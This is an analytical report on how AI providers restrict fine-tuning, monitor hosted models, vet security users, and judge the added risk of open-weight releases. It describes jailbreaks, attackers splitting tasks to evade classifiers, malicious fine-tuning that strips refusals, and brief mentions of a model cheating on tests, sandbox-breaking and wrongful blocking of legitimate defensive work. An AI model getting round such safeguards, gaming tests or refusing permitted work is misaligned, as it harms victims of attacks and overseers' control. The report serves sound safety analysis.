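Other people in the industry find the stated reason plausible. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, says that fine-tuning works but costs too much, takes too long and carries too much risk compared with giving a strong model better context and tools. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells such tools, so the article's enthusiasm for them may reflect the company's commercial interest.

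Some customers still wanted the older method. In February 2026 Microsoft, which offers OpenAI models through its own cloud, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers. davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of these models. Overall demand may well have fallen while remaining strong among a small group.

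### What companies offer now

Developers offer hosted fine-tuning for considerably fewer closed models now than in late 2025. At that time, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology, listed it for three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, OpenAI's o4-mini, five Gemini models and one Claude model.

The Claude model was Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service. Bedrock was then the only fully managed way to fine-tune any Claude model. In June 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and only one region offered it. By then customers could no longer start new fine-tuning jobs. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model entered its retirement period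 in that region on 10 March 2026, which ended new fine-tuning, and shut down on 10 September. Sawers was therefore out of date in May when he described Claude on Bedrock as a remaining alternative.

Google still offers fine-tuning, but through fewer interfaces than before. Its simpler interface for developers has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025), which directed customers to Google Cloud. In July 2026, the Google Cloud guide to fine-tuning used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. Google hosts the tuned model and gives the customer an address for sending requests to it. The guide has no step for downloading the weights.

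Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, works differently because it lets customers fine-tune open-weight models and download the tuned weights. *Manage Checkpoints*, part of Tinker's documentation, explains how to export the weights, run them elsewhere or publish them on Hugging Face. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows it to monitor customers' activity but does not require it to. The company can immediately suspend a customer who breaks its rules or creates a security risk.

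Once someone has downloaded one of Thinking Machines' own open models, the company can control its use only through legal means. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids disabling or removing a model's protective measures to produce prohibited content. To enforce this, the company would first have to learn that someone had done so on a computer it can't see. By contrast, its *tml free research api tier terms of service* forbids users of a separate research service to fine-tune the company's models or obtain their weights through it.

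Large cloud companies also fine-tune open models for customers. AWS added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and DeepSeek models to its service in March (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1.

| Service | Models | Can customers start new training? | Can they take the tuned weights? |
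|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some older closed models | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 | No |
| Google Cloud | Some Gemini models | Yes, for supported models | No; Google hosts the result |
| Anthropic through Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | No, since March 2026 | No |
| Tinker | Open-weight models | Yes | Yes |
| AWS SageMaker | Open-weight models | Yes | The original weights are already public |

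A model can run on a computer at a customer's site without the customer having the weights. On 1 December 2026 AWS and Anthropic announced a way to run Claude inside customers' own facilities, but EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* reports that AWS will be responsible for operating it.

### Whether this is a workable middle course

Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as a stage before open weights. This is reasonable when the weights stay on the server and the provider knows its customers, audits their models and watches how they use them. An auditor that misses 44% of attacks is useful as one of several barriers, but it is too weak to be the main protection for a very dangerous model that anyone with a payment card can retrain. For such a model, a provider would do better to start with a small number of vetted organisations, so that people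 could review each fine-tuning job.

A customer who downloads a model fine-tuned on Tinker has open weights, so the provider's checks cover only what happens before the download. But the models on Tinker are mostly open already, and an attacker could fine-tune them on rented computers without showing anyone the data. Tinker therefore gives the provider some visibility it would otherwise lack. But it also makes large models easier to modify for people who lack the hardware or expertise, including people who intend harm. Whether it increases the risk depends on how seriously the company checks its customers, and its terms do not require it to check them.

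The shrinking choice of tunable closed models most affects customers who cannot get what they need from a prompt. In *Allowlist request*, a forum post from June 2026, Dev_Team1 asked Google for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for live interviews, where answers have to come quickly. The team had tried everything it could with prompts and wanted the model to match the team's style and decisions more closely. In another post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer described running a service on a tuned version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June 2026, and at the time of the post Google had no tunable Gemini 3 model to replace it.

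Large companies with their own machine-learning teams have other options. Sawers quotes a comment by Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, that a small elite is training models on its own hardware more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts and tools. Neither approach suits a small firm that needs fine-tuning but can't afford a machine-learning team. The same may be true for people working in languages that the best closed models handle badly.

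The restriction also affects safety researchers. Egler and colleagues could test their auditor on OpenAI's models because the company let outsiders fine-tune them. After January, researchers who want to repeat the work on OpenAI's newer closed models will need a special arrangement with the company.

Customers who still need fine-tuning can move to open-weight models. OpenAI will then have fewer altered copies of its own models to worry about, but some of these customers will train models where no provider examines the data or the resulting models.

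## What monitoring under API access catches and misses

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can stop a dangerous request before the user gets an answer, and can search its records later for misuse it missed. Providers have caught spies, fraudsters and rival developers this way. But they can't tell what share of misuse they catch, and the filters that stop attackers also hinder people defending against attacks.

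### A suspicious request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 to write a program that exploits a flaw in a company's server. The person could be a criminal or a tester the company hired, and both might use the same words. Anthropic has several chances to intervene.

| Layer | What it works from | Possible result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | The model declines | Before the answer |
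| Classifier | Everything the model reads, including files and search results | The request stops | Before or during the answer |
| Redirection | Requests that the classifier stopped | A weaker model answers, or refuses in turn | Before the answer |
| Later review | Stored traffic and tips from outside | Staff open an investigation | After the answer |
| Account ban | The findings of the investigation | The user loses access | After the answer |
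| Sharing of intelligence | The findings of the investigation | Authorities and other companies get a warning | After the answer |

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check material that the user never typed, such as a web page the model found, so a harmless question can trigger one. Redirection to a weaker model is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but companies using Fable through the API have to set it up themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which would help someone copy the model, get no answer from any model.

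The later layers depend more on people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who learn of suspicious activity from automated tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user was. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

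A hired security tester has a legitimate reason to want an exploit, but a classifier cannot confirm that reason from the request. Anthropic addresses this by offering vetted users the same model with looser filters, under the name Mythos.

When it brought Fable 5 back after the June suspension, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

- Prohibited use includes ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. Fable's classifiers should block all of it.
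- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and writing exploits. Professionals do this daily, but Fable's classifiers block it because Anthropic can't tell who has permission.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers let many of these requests through but still block a large fraction.
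- Benign use includes secure coding, log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. The classifiers are not meant to block any of it.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe. It calls this extra caution a "safety margin", and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With a wider margin, the classifiers catch more attacks but also block more legitimate work.

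Anthropic used the same reasoning for biology. It says that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it release Fable 5 while it worked on a more precise one, rather than hold the model back from everyone.

Some details of the design have changed since June. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked requests in cybersecurity, but the newer Opus 5 now answers those in biology. The classifiers now also cover a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

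The drop in blocks doesn't show whether that is true. Suppose the filters on Fable 5.1 blocked 100 requests, of which 10 were harmful. At the new rate, Fable 5.2 would block about 45. If those 45 include all 10 harmful requests, wrongful blocks have fallen from 90 to 35 with no loss of safety. If they include only 5, part of the drop came from letting harmful requests through. Anyone checking the claim would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses.

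### How well the classifiers hold

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on many different harmful requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. An external partner sent single harmful requests, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

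A weakness came to light within days of the launch. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but other techniques may work differently. Anthropic acknowledges that AISI and its American counterpart also found a range of weaknesses in the classifiers for earlier Claude models, both before and after deployment.

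Such repairs reach every user at once, but they depend on someone reporting the weakness. Anthropic now runs a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks, but a criminal who finds one has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

Some jailbreaks matter much more than others. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale, from 0 to 4, based on four questions: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. One example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale applies the marginal-risk standard to a closed model and has the same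 difficulty with baselines, since a miss that seems unimportant to an expert may still give a beginner something new.

### What providers report catching

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They broke the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was helping with legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

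Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets. Refusal training and classifiers had failed to stop the individual tasks, but later review caught the campaign as a whole. The ten days don't include the time the attackers worked before they were detected.

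Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists the seven areas of harm: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and illicit distillation. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case, but a ban can't undo any help the users had already received.

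Only one of the cases, an instance of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is weak evidence that the stronger safeguards worked, because Fable had been publicly available for only about two months of the period, and any misuse that Anthropic missed would not appear among the cases.

In another study, which covered more cases in less depth, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that attackers were using AI beyond preparation, in later and more complex stages of their operations.

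Other providers publish similar accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model, and said its systems had recognised the attack in real time. A network can contain many accounts and a campaign can contain many prompts, so the companies can't be ranked by these numbers.

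### Why the reports give no detection rate

A detection rate compares the misuse a provider catches with all the misuse there is:

detection rate = cases caught ÷ (cases caught + cases missed)

The reports give only a partial count of the accounts caught and no count of those missed. The 832 accounts Anthropic studied include only banned accounts that it knew enough about to study closely. The published evidence is consistent with Anthropic having missed 100 accounts like these, which would mean it caught 89% of the total, or 8,000, which would mean it caught 9%.

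The cases were also selected for being unusual. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO quotes Anthropic's explanation that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. They show what capable attackers try, but not what most misusers do. A rise in bans from one year to the next could mean that there are more attackers or that the provider has become better at finding them.

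Providers could publish better evidence of how well their monitoring works. They could have testers pose as customers and report how many the whole system catches and how quickly, though this would only measure detection of attacks the testers thought of. They could also check whether they had already found the cases that outsiders discover independently, such as when a security firm investigating a break-in finds traces of a model's help. If a provider had already found 20 of 50 such cases, its detection rate for that kind of misuse would be about 40%. The estimate would be rough because outsiders mostly find attacks that did visible damage. Since Anthropic's investigators already receive tips from partners, the company could at least report how many of its cases began with one.

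### How layers combine

Even with a known miss rate for each layer, a provider would need to know whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a classifier misses 20% of harmful requests, the model's refusal training 30% and later review 50%. If the failures are independent, the share that escapes all three is:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 200 would get past the classifier, and the model would answer 60 of those. Later review would catch 30 of the 60, but those users would already have their answers by the time they were banned. Overall, 6% of the harmful requests would succeed, and half of those would go undetected.

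It is optimistic to assume that the layers fail independently. At the other extreme, the 200 requests that fool the classifier might also fool every other layer. Then 20% would get through, which is the maximum possible given the best layer's failure rate. The true share is probably somewhere in between. For instance, one harmful request in ten might come from an expert who can get past all three layers, while the failures on the rest are independent.

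| How the failures overlap | Requests out of 1,000 that escape every layer |
|---|---|
| Independent | 30 |
| Experts send one in ten and always get through | 110 |
| The classifier's misses get past every other layer too | 200 |

In the middle case, the experts account for 100 of the 110. Each layer's average miss rate is unchanged, but the system stops nearly everyone except the people most able to do harm.

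This affects where a provider should direct its effort. A fourth layer that misses half of what reaches it cuts the total from 30 to 15 if failures are independent, but achieves nothing if it has the same weakness as every other layer. Refusal training and classifiers are likely to share weaknesses because both judge the content of a conversation, so a task that gets past one by looking innocent will often get past the other. Later review can draw on different evidence, such as patterns across many accounts or a warning from a victim. The espionage campaign fits this explanation, because each task looked harmless alone and only the larger pattern exposed the attackers.

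### Where providers cannot see

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That is an average of nearly 700 per account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said that some of the access came through services that resell Claude and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

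If the allegation is right, Anthropic's checks at sign-up were weak, since they let thousands of false customers open accounts. A ban also does little to stop someone who can open another account. Anthropic did eventually find the accounts, partly because distillation requires an enormous volume of traffic. But a person who wants help with one attack needs only one account and may send only a few dozen requests, which leaves much less traffic to detect. The case is therefore stronger evidence that identity checks are weak than that later detection is reliable.

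When a company resells access, the provider knows the company but not the customers who write the requests, even if every account is real. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets rules for vetted users of a less restricted model, requires security firms to get separate approval before using their access for clients. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and clients may receive only finished work. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers send prompts to the model. These terms restrain honest firms, but Anthropic would have to notice the resale before it could enforce them against others.

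Attackers can also divide their work among several providers, or between a hosted model and an open one on their own computers. Each provider then sees only part of the activity, which may look harmless. Sharing intelligence helps providers connect the parts, but one of them has to become suspicious first.

Some customers have contracts under which the provider does not keep their data. Anthropic, for example, exempts some organisations from its 30-day retention rule and lets them use the less restricted models internally with no retention. On Amazon Bedrock, which does not yet support human review of automated safety alerts, the Cyber Verification Program is open only to organisations with an exemption. Classifiers can still act on exempt organisations' requests as they arrive, but if a new kind of attack is discovered later, investigators have no stored conversations to search. Anthropic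 is preparing an arrangement in which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control.

Monitoring customers also doesn't cover what happens inside the developer's own company. According to OpenAI (2026), the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, and the company had left its usual classifiers off during the test to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The break-in therefore provides little evidence about whether those classifiers work on customers' requests.

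### What monitoring costs honest users

Later review requires the provider to keep people's conversations. Anthropic says it uses these records only for safety, logs every time staff look at them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases. A customer with secrets must still trust the company's staff and security. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the retention policy. The same evaluators could not measure the model fully, since it refused some questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. So the safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about its model.

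Specialists get wrongful refusals far more often than most users. Anthropic's launch figure, under 5% of sessions, is an average that includes millions of people who never mention a biological or computer virus. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work", and the help page for Fable advises against using it for professional biology research or drug development.

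To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges customers for requests that its classifiers block over biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. It does not charge for requests blocked over cybersecurity before the model has produced any output. Anthropic says it charges in the categories with the lowest rates of false alarms, which implies that its cybersecurity classifier has a higher rate.

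To investigate a break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that commercial models blocked this work because it meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys in the log, inside the company.

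Hugging Face's account does not name the providers or say how much time the company lost. Fortune (2026) described one unnamed American model, while the company's own text refers to several. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open models, so it has an interest in showing their value. Even so, it wrote that although the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", this was no argument against having them on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own equipment before an attack.

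Anthropic's published categories include log analysis, incident response and the study of malware among the uses that Fable's classifiers should allow. That policy may not help much in practice, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, and a log of an attack consists largely of the attacker's commands. A wide safety margin makes the classifiers more likely to block such logs wrongly.

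### Vetted access and who can get it

Vetted access is the main reply to this complaint, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the break-in.

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and another earlier scheme into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. All three of the program's tiers now include Mythos 5.2. Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

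| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | What they must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Identity, and a business registration number for organisations; a description of their security work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | A professional record, stricter security controls and background checks on staff | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
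| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier does not allow | Up to 25 | None |

The Defense tier covers the work that Hugging Face needed to do, and its requirements are fairly light. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. But the intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a single weekend, so a company that applied after discovering such an attack might not get an answer until most of the damage was done. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be wrongly blocked.

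The Red Team tier is harder for small firms to qualify for. An established testing company can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with professional certificates, and a document or client reference from the past 12 months. A solo penetration tester without a registered organisation can get only Defense access, however skilled they are.

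These rules make sense because the tier lets people write working exploits, a fake company is easy to invent, and a tester working alone has no colleague to notice misuse. But they rely on paperwork that established firms tend to have, which is an imperfect sign of honesty. A criminal group with money could set up a company and wait a year.

Applying can also be harder for organizations outside the United States. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government. A power company in another country may not want to describe its weak points to a foreign government, or may have trouble proving its authority to officials who don't know its regulator. Professional certificates and public registries are also more available in some countries than in others.

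Perhaps the most exposed group is organisations with no security staff. Anthropic says the Defense tier is for security teams and other employees who regularly do security work, so the only technician at a small clinic may never think to apply. Large customers have an easier route because, as Pogorelec notes, companies with an Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme.

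On a test of 1,829 previously published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. The older Opus 4.8, which answers cybersecurity requests blocked on Fable, probably does worse than either. Its own safeguards also stay on.

Anthropic offers some help to defenders who could not use or afford vetted access. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* had earlier announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. These schemes let a volunteer project benefit from the strongest model without anyone there passing a background check. But the projects receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and Anthropic decides whom to help and with what. Scans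 also prepare people for future attacks, whereas a small organisation already under attack needs a model that will read its logs. If the organisation has not already been vetted, an open-weight model may be the only capable one that will do this.

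## How much risk an open release adds

By the summer of 2026, the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can use a new capability without a provider monitoring its use. Public tests offer less evidence about biology, where preparation also takes longer. By early October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, but investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

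### Turning the definition into a test

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Nobody can observe both, so developers compare capabilities instead:

added capability = the most an attacker could get from the new model − the most the attacker could get without it

A little training removes a model's refusals, so a developer has to attack the new model to estimate what an attacker could get from it. What the attacker could get without it depends on the baseline, which might be older open models or closed models, with or without working safeguards. Even good estimates of both leave out how many people would use the new capability and how well their targets could cope.

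### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger version as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who could retrain a model of this quality but not build one, and who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They then did the retraining themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods.

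The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then made one version for biology and one for hacking. They trained the biology version on laboratory questions and gave it a web browser. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight rivals.

| Biology test | What it measures | Result against o3 | Result against open-weight rivals |
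|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that people rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better, even before the fine-tuning |

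OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. A version of gpt-oss that mostly scored below o3 was therefore probably below that level too. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, this version scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than R1. Most of the improvement from fine-tuning came from removing refusals and from the browser. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

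The hacking version barely improved. It was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles its gain was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up on a promising approach.

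Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws could pay for that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably give an attacker away.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little marginal risk, which contributed to its decision to publish the model. The comparisons behind that conclusion may overstate the added risk, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, and those models may be more dangerous than their scores suggest. The biology comparison may also understate the added risk. It used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what attackers could get by tricking the public version. If most attackers could not get that much from o3, gpt-oss added more for them than the comparison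 implies.

The study also used small datasets and simple tools, and did not retrain the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Better tools appear after a release, and people can connect them to weights they downloaded years earlier. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, although anyone with the weights can test its conclusion.

### Inkling and a baseline that moves

Thinking Machines faced the same decision with Inkling in 2026. Its staff tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and its responses to harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested it before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case.

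In Thinking Machines' internal tests, Inkling performed similarly to other open-weight models. The company concluded from all three kinds of testing that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. It sees such a finding as important but not sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful capability easier to use.

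The two companies used different baselines. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with a closed model it had placed below a fixed danger level. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the comparison with other open models, which were far more capable by July 2026 than a year earlier. A standard of "no worse than what is already available" therefore permits a more dangerous model each year. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in their own study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases that each add a little risk could eventually reach a dangerous level.

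Ten releases that each add 5% raise the total by 63% only if nothing else changes. Suppose instead that better defences reduce the risk by 3% between releases:

(1.05 × 0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 1.20, a rise of 20%

If defences reduce the risk by 5% each time, the total ends slightly below where it began, so small additions do not always add up to a large danger.

Recent releases have improved by much more than 5% at a time, at least in hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known browser flaws, Z.AI reports scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 (June 2026), 32.2% for Kimi K3 (July) and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 (August). The second score is 32% higher than the first, and the third is 69% higher than the second. These scores don't measure risk itself, but increases this large would stand out even if each model were compared only with the one before it.

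The danger grows if every developer justifies a release on the grounds that a rival will soon publish something similar, even though each may be right that holding back alone achieves little. Measuring risk against a fixed date would help. If regulators or developers agreed to allow no more than 15% above the risk at that date, the third release to raise risk by 5% would break the limit, since 1.05³ is about 1.16. But the releases come from competing companies in different countries, so someone would have to track the total increase across all of them.

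### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed public estimate of lead time. It puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI used two types of test:

- Narrow tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. The 70 tasks range from ones that a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each.
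- Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In a separate test, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The table adds two newer comparisons: Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5. For both, the time gap is counted from the closed model's announcement to the release of the open weights.

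| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
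| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, newer cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 |

The "4 to 7 months" figure describes GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the long attack, where it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model. The narrowing of the gap since 2025 is also less certain than the two ranges suggest, because they overlap and the 2026 figure is based on two models.

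In July, AISI said it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. By the end of August, the open model GLM-5.3 had matched one of them on Anthropic's test. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, got a more reassuring result. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3's performance on multistage attacks followed a progression that Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2. GLM-5.3 therefore began that progression about eight months after GPT-5.2.

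Open models also cost much less to run. A full-length attempt at a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so an attacker's costs might differ. But a lower price lets an attacker make many more attempts for the same money, which a comparison of success rates doesn't account for.

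In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If each attempt cost $85, an attacker could make ten for $850. On a real network, however, the nine failures might set off alarms. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no penalty for triggering an alert, and a deliberate route through the network. The result applies to small, weakly defended companies where the attacker already has a way in.

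Average scores can also hide the most important difference between models. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of building an exploit, and K3 scored 32%. But it did not reach the final stage, running arbitrary code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The leading closed models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, reached that stage for an average of 20 flaws.

Some news reports had described the gap as smaller. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. But in CAISI's ExploitBench test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% and 40.7% for those two models. GLM-5.2 did have fewer safeguards. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI tried, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating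 a malicious purpose.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company kept the design of GLM-5.2 and trained the model further on simulated tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model also became much better at exploiting flaws, which Z.AI had not intended. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but 54.4% at building exploits, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

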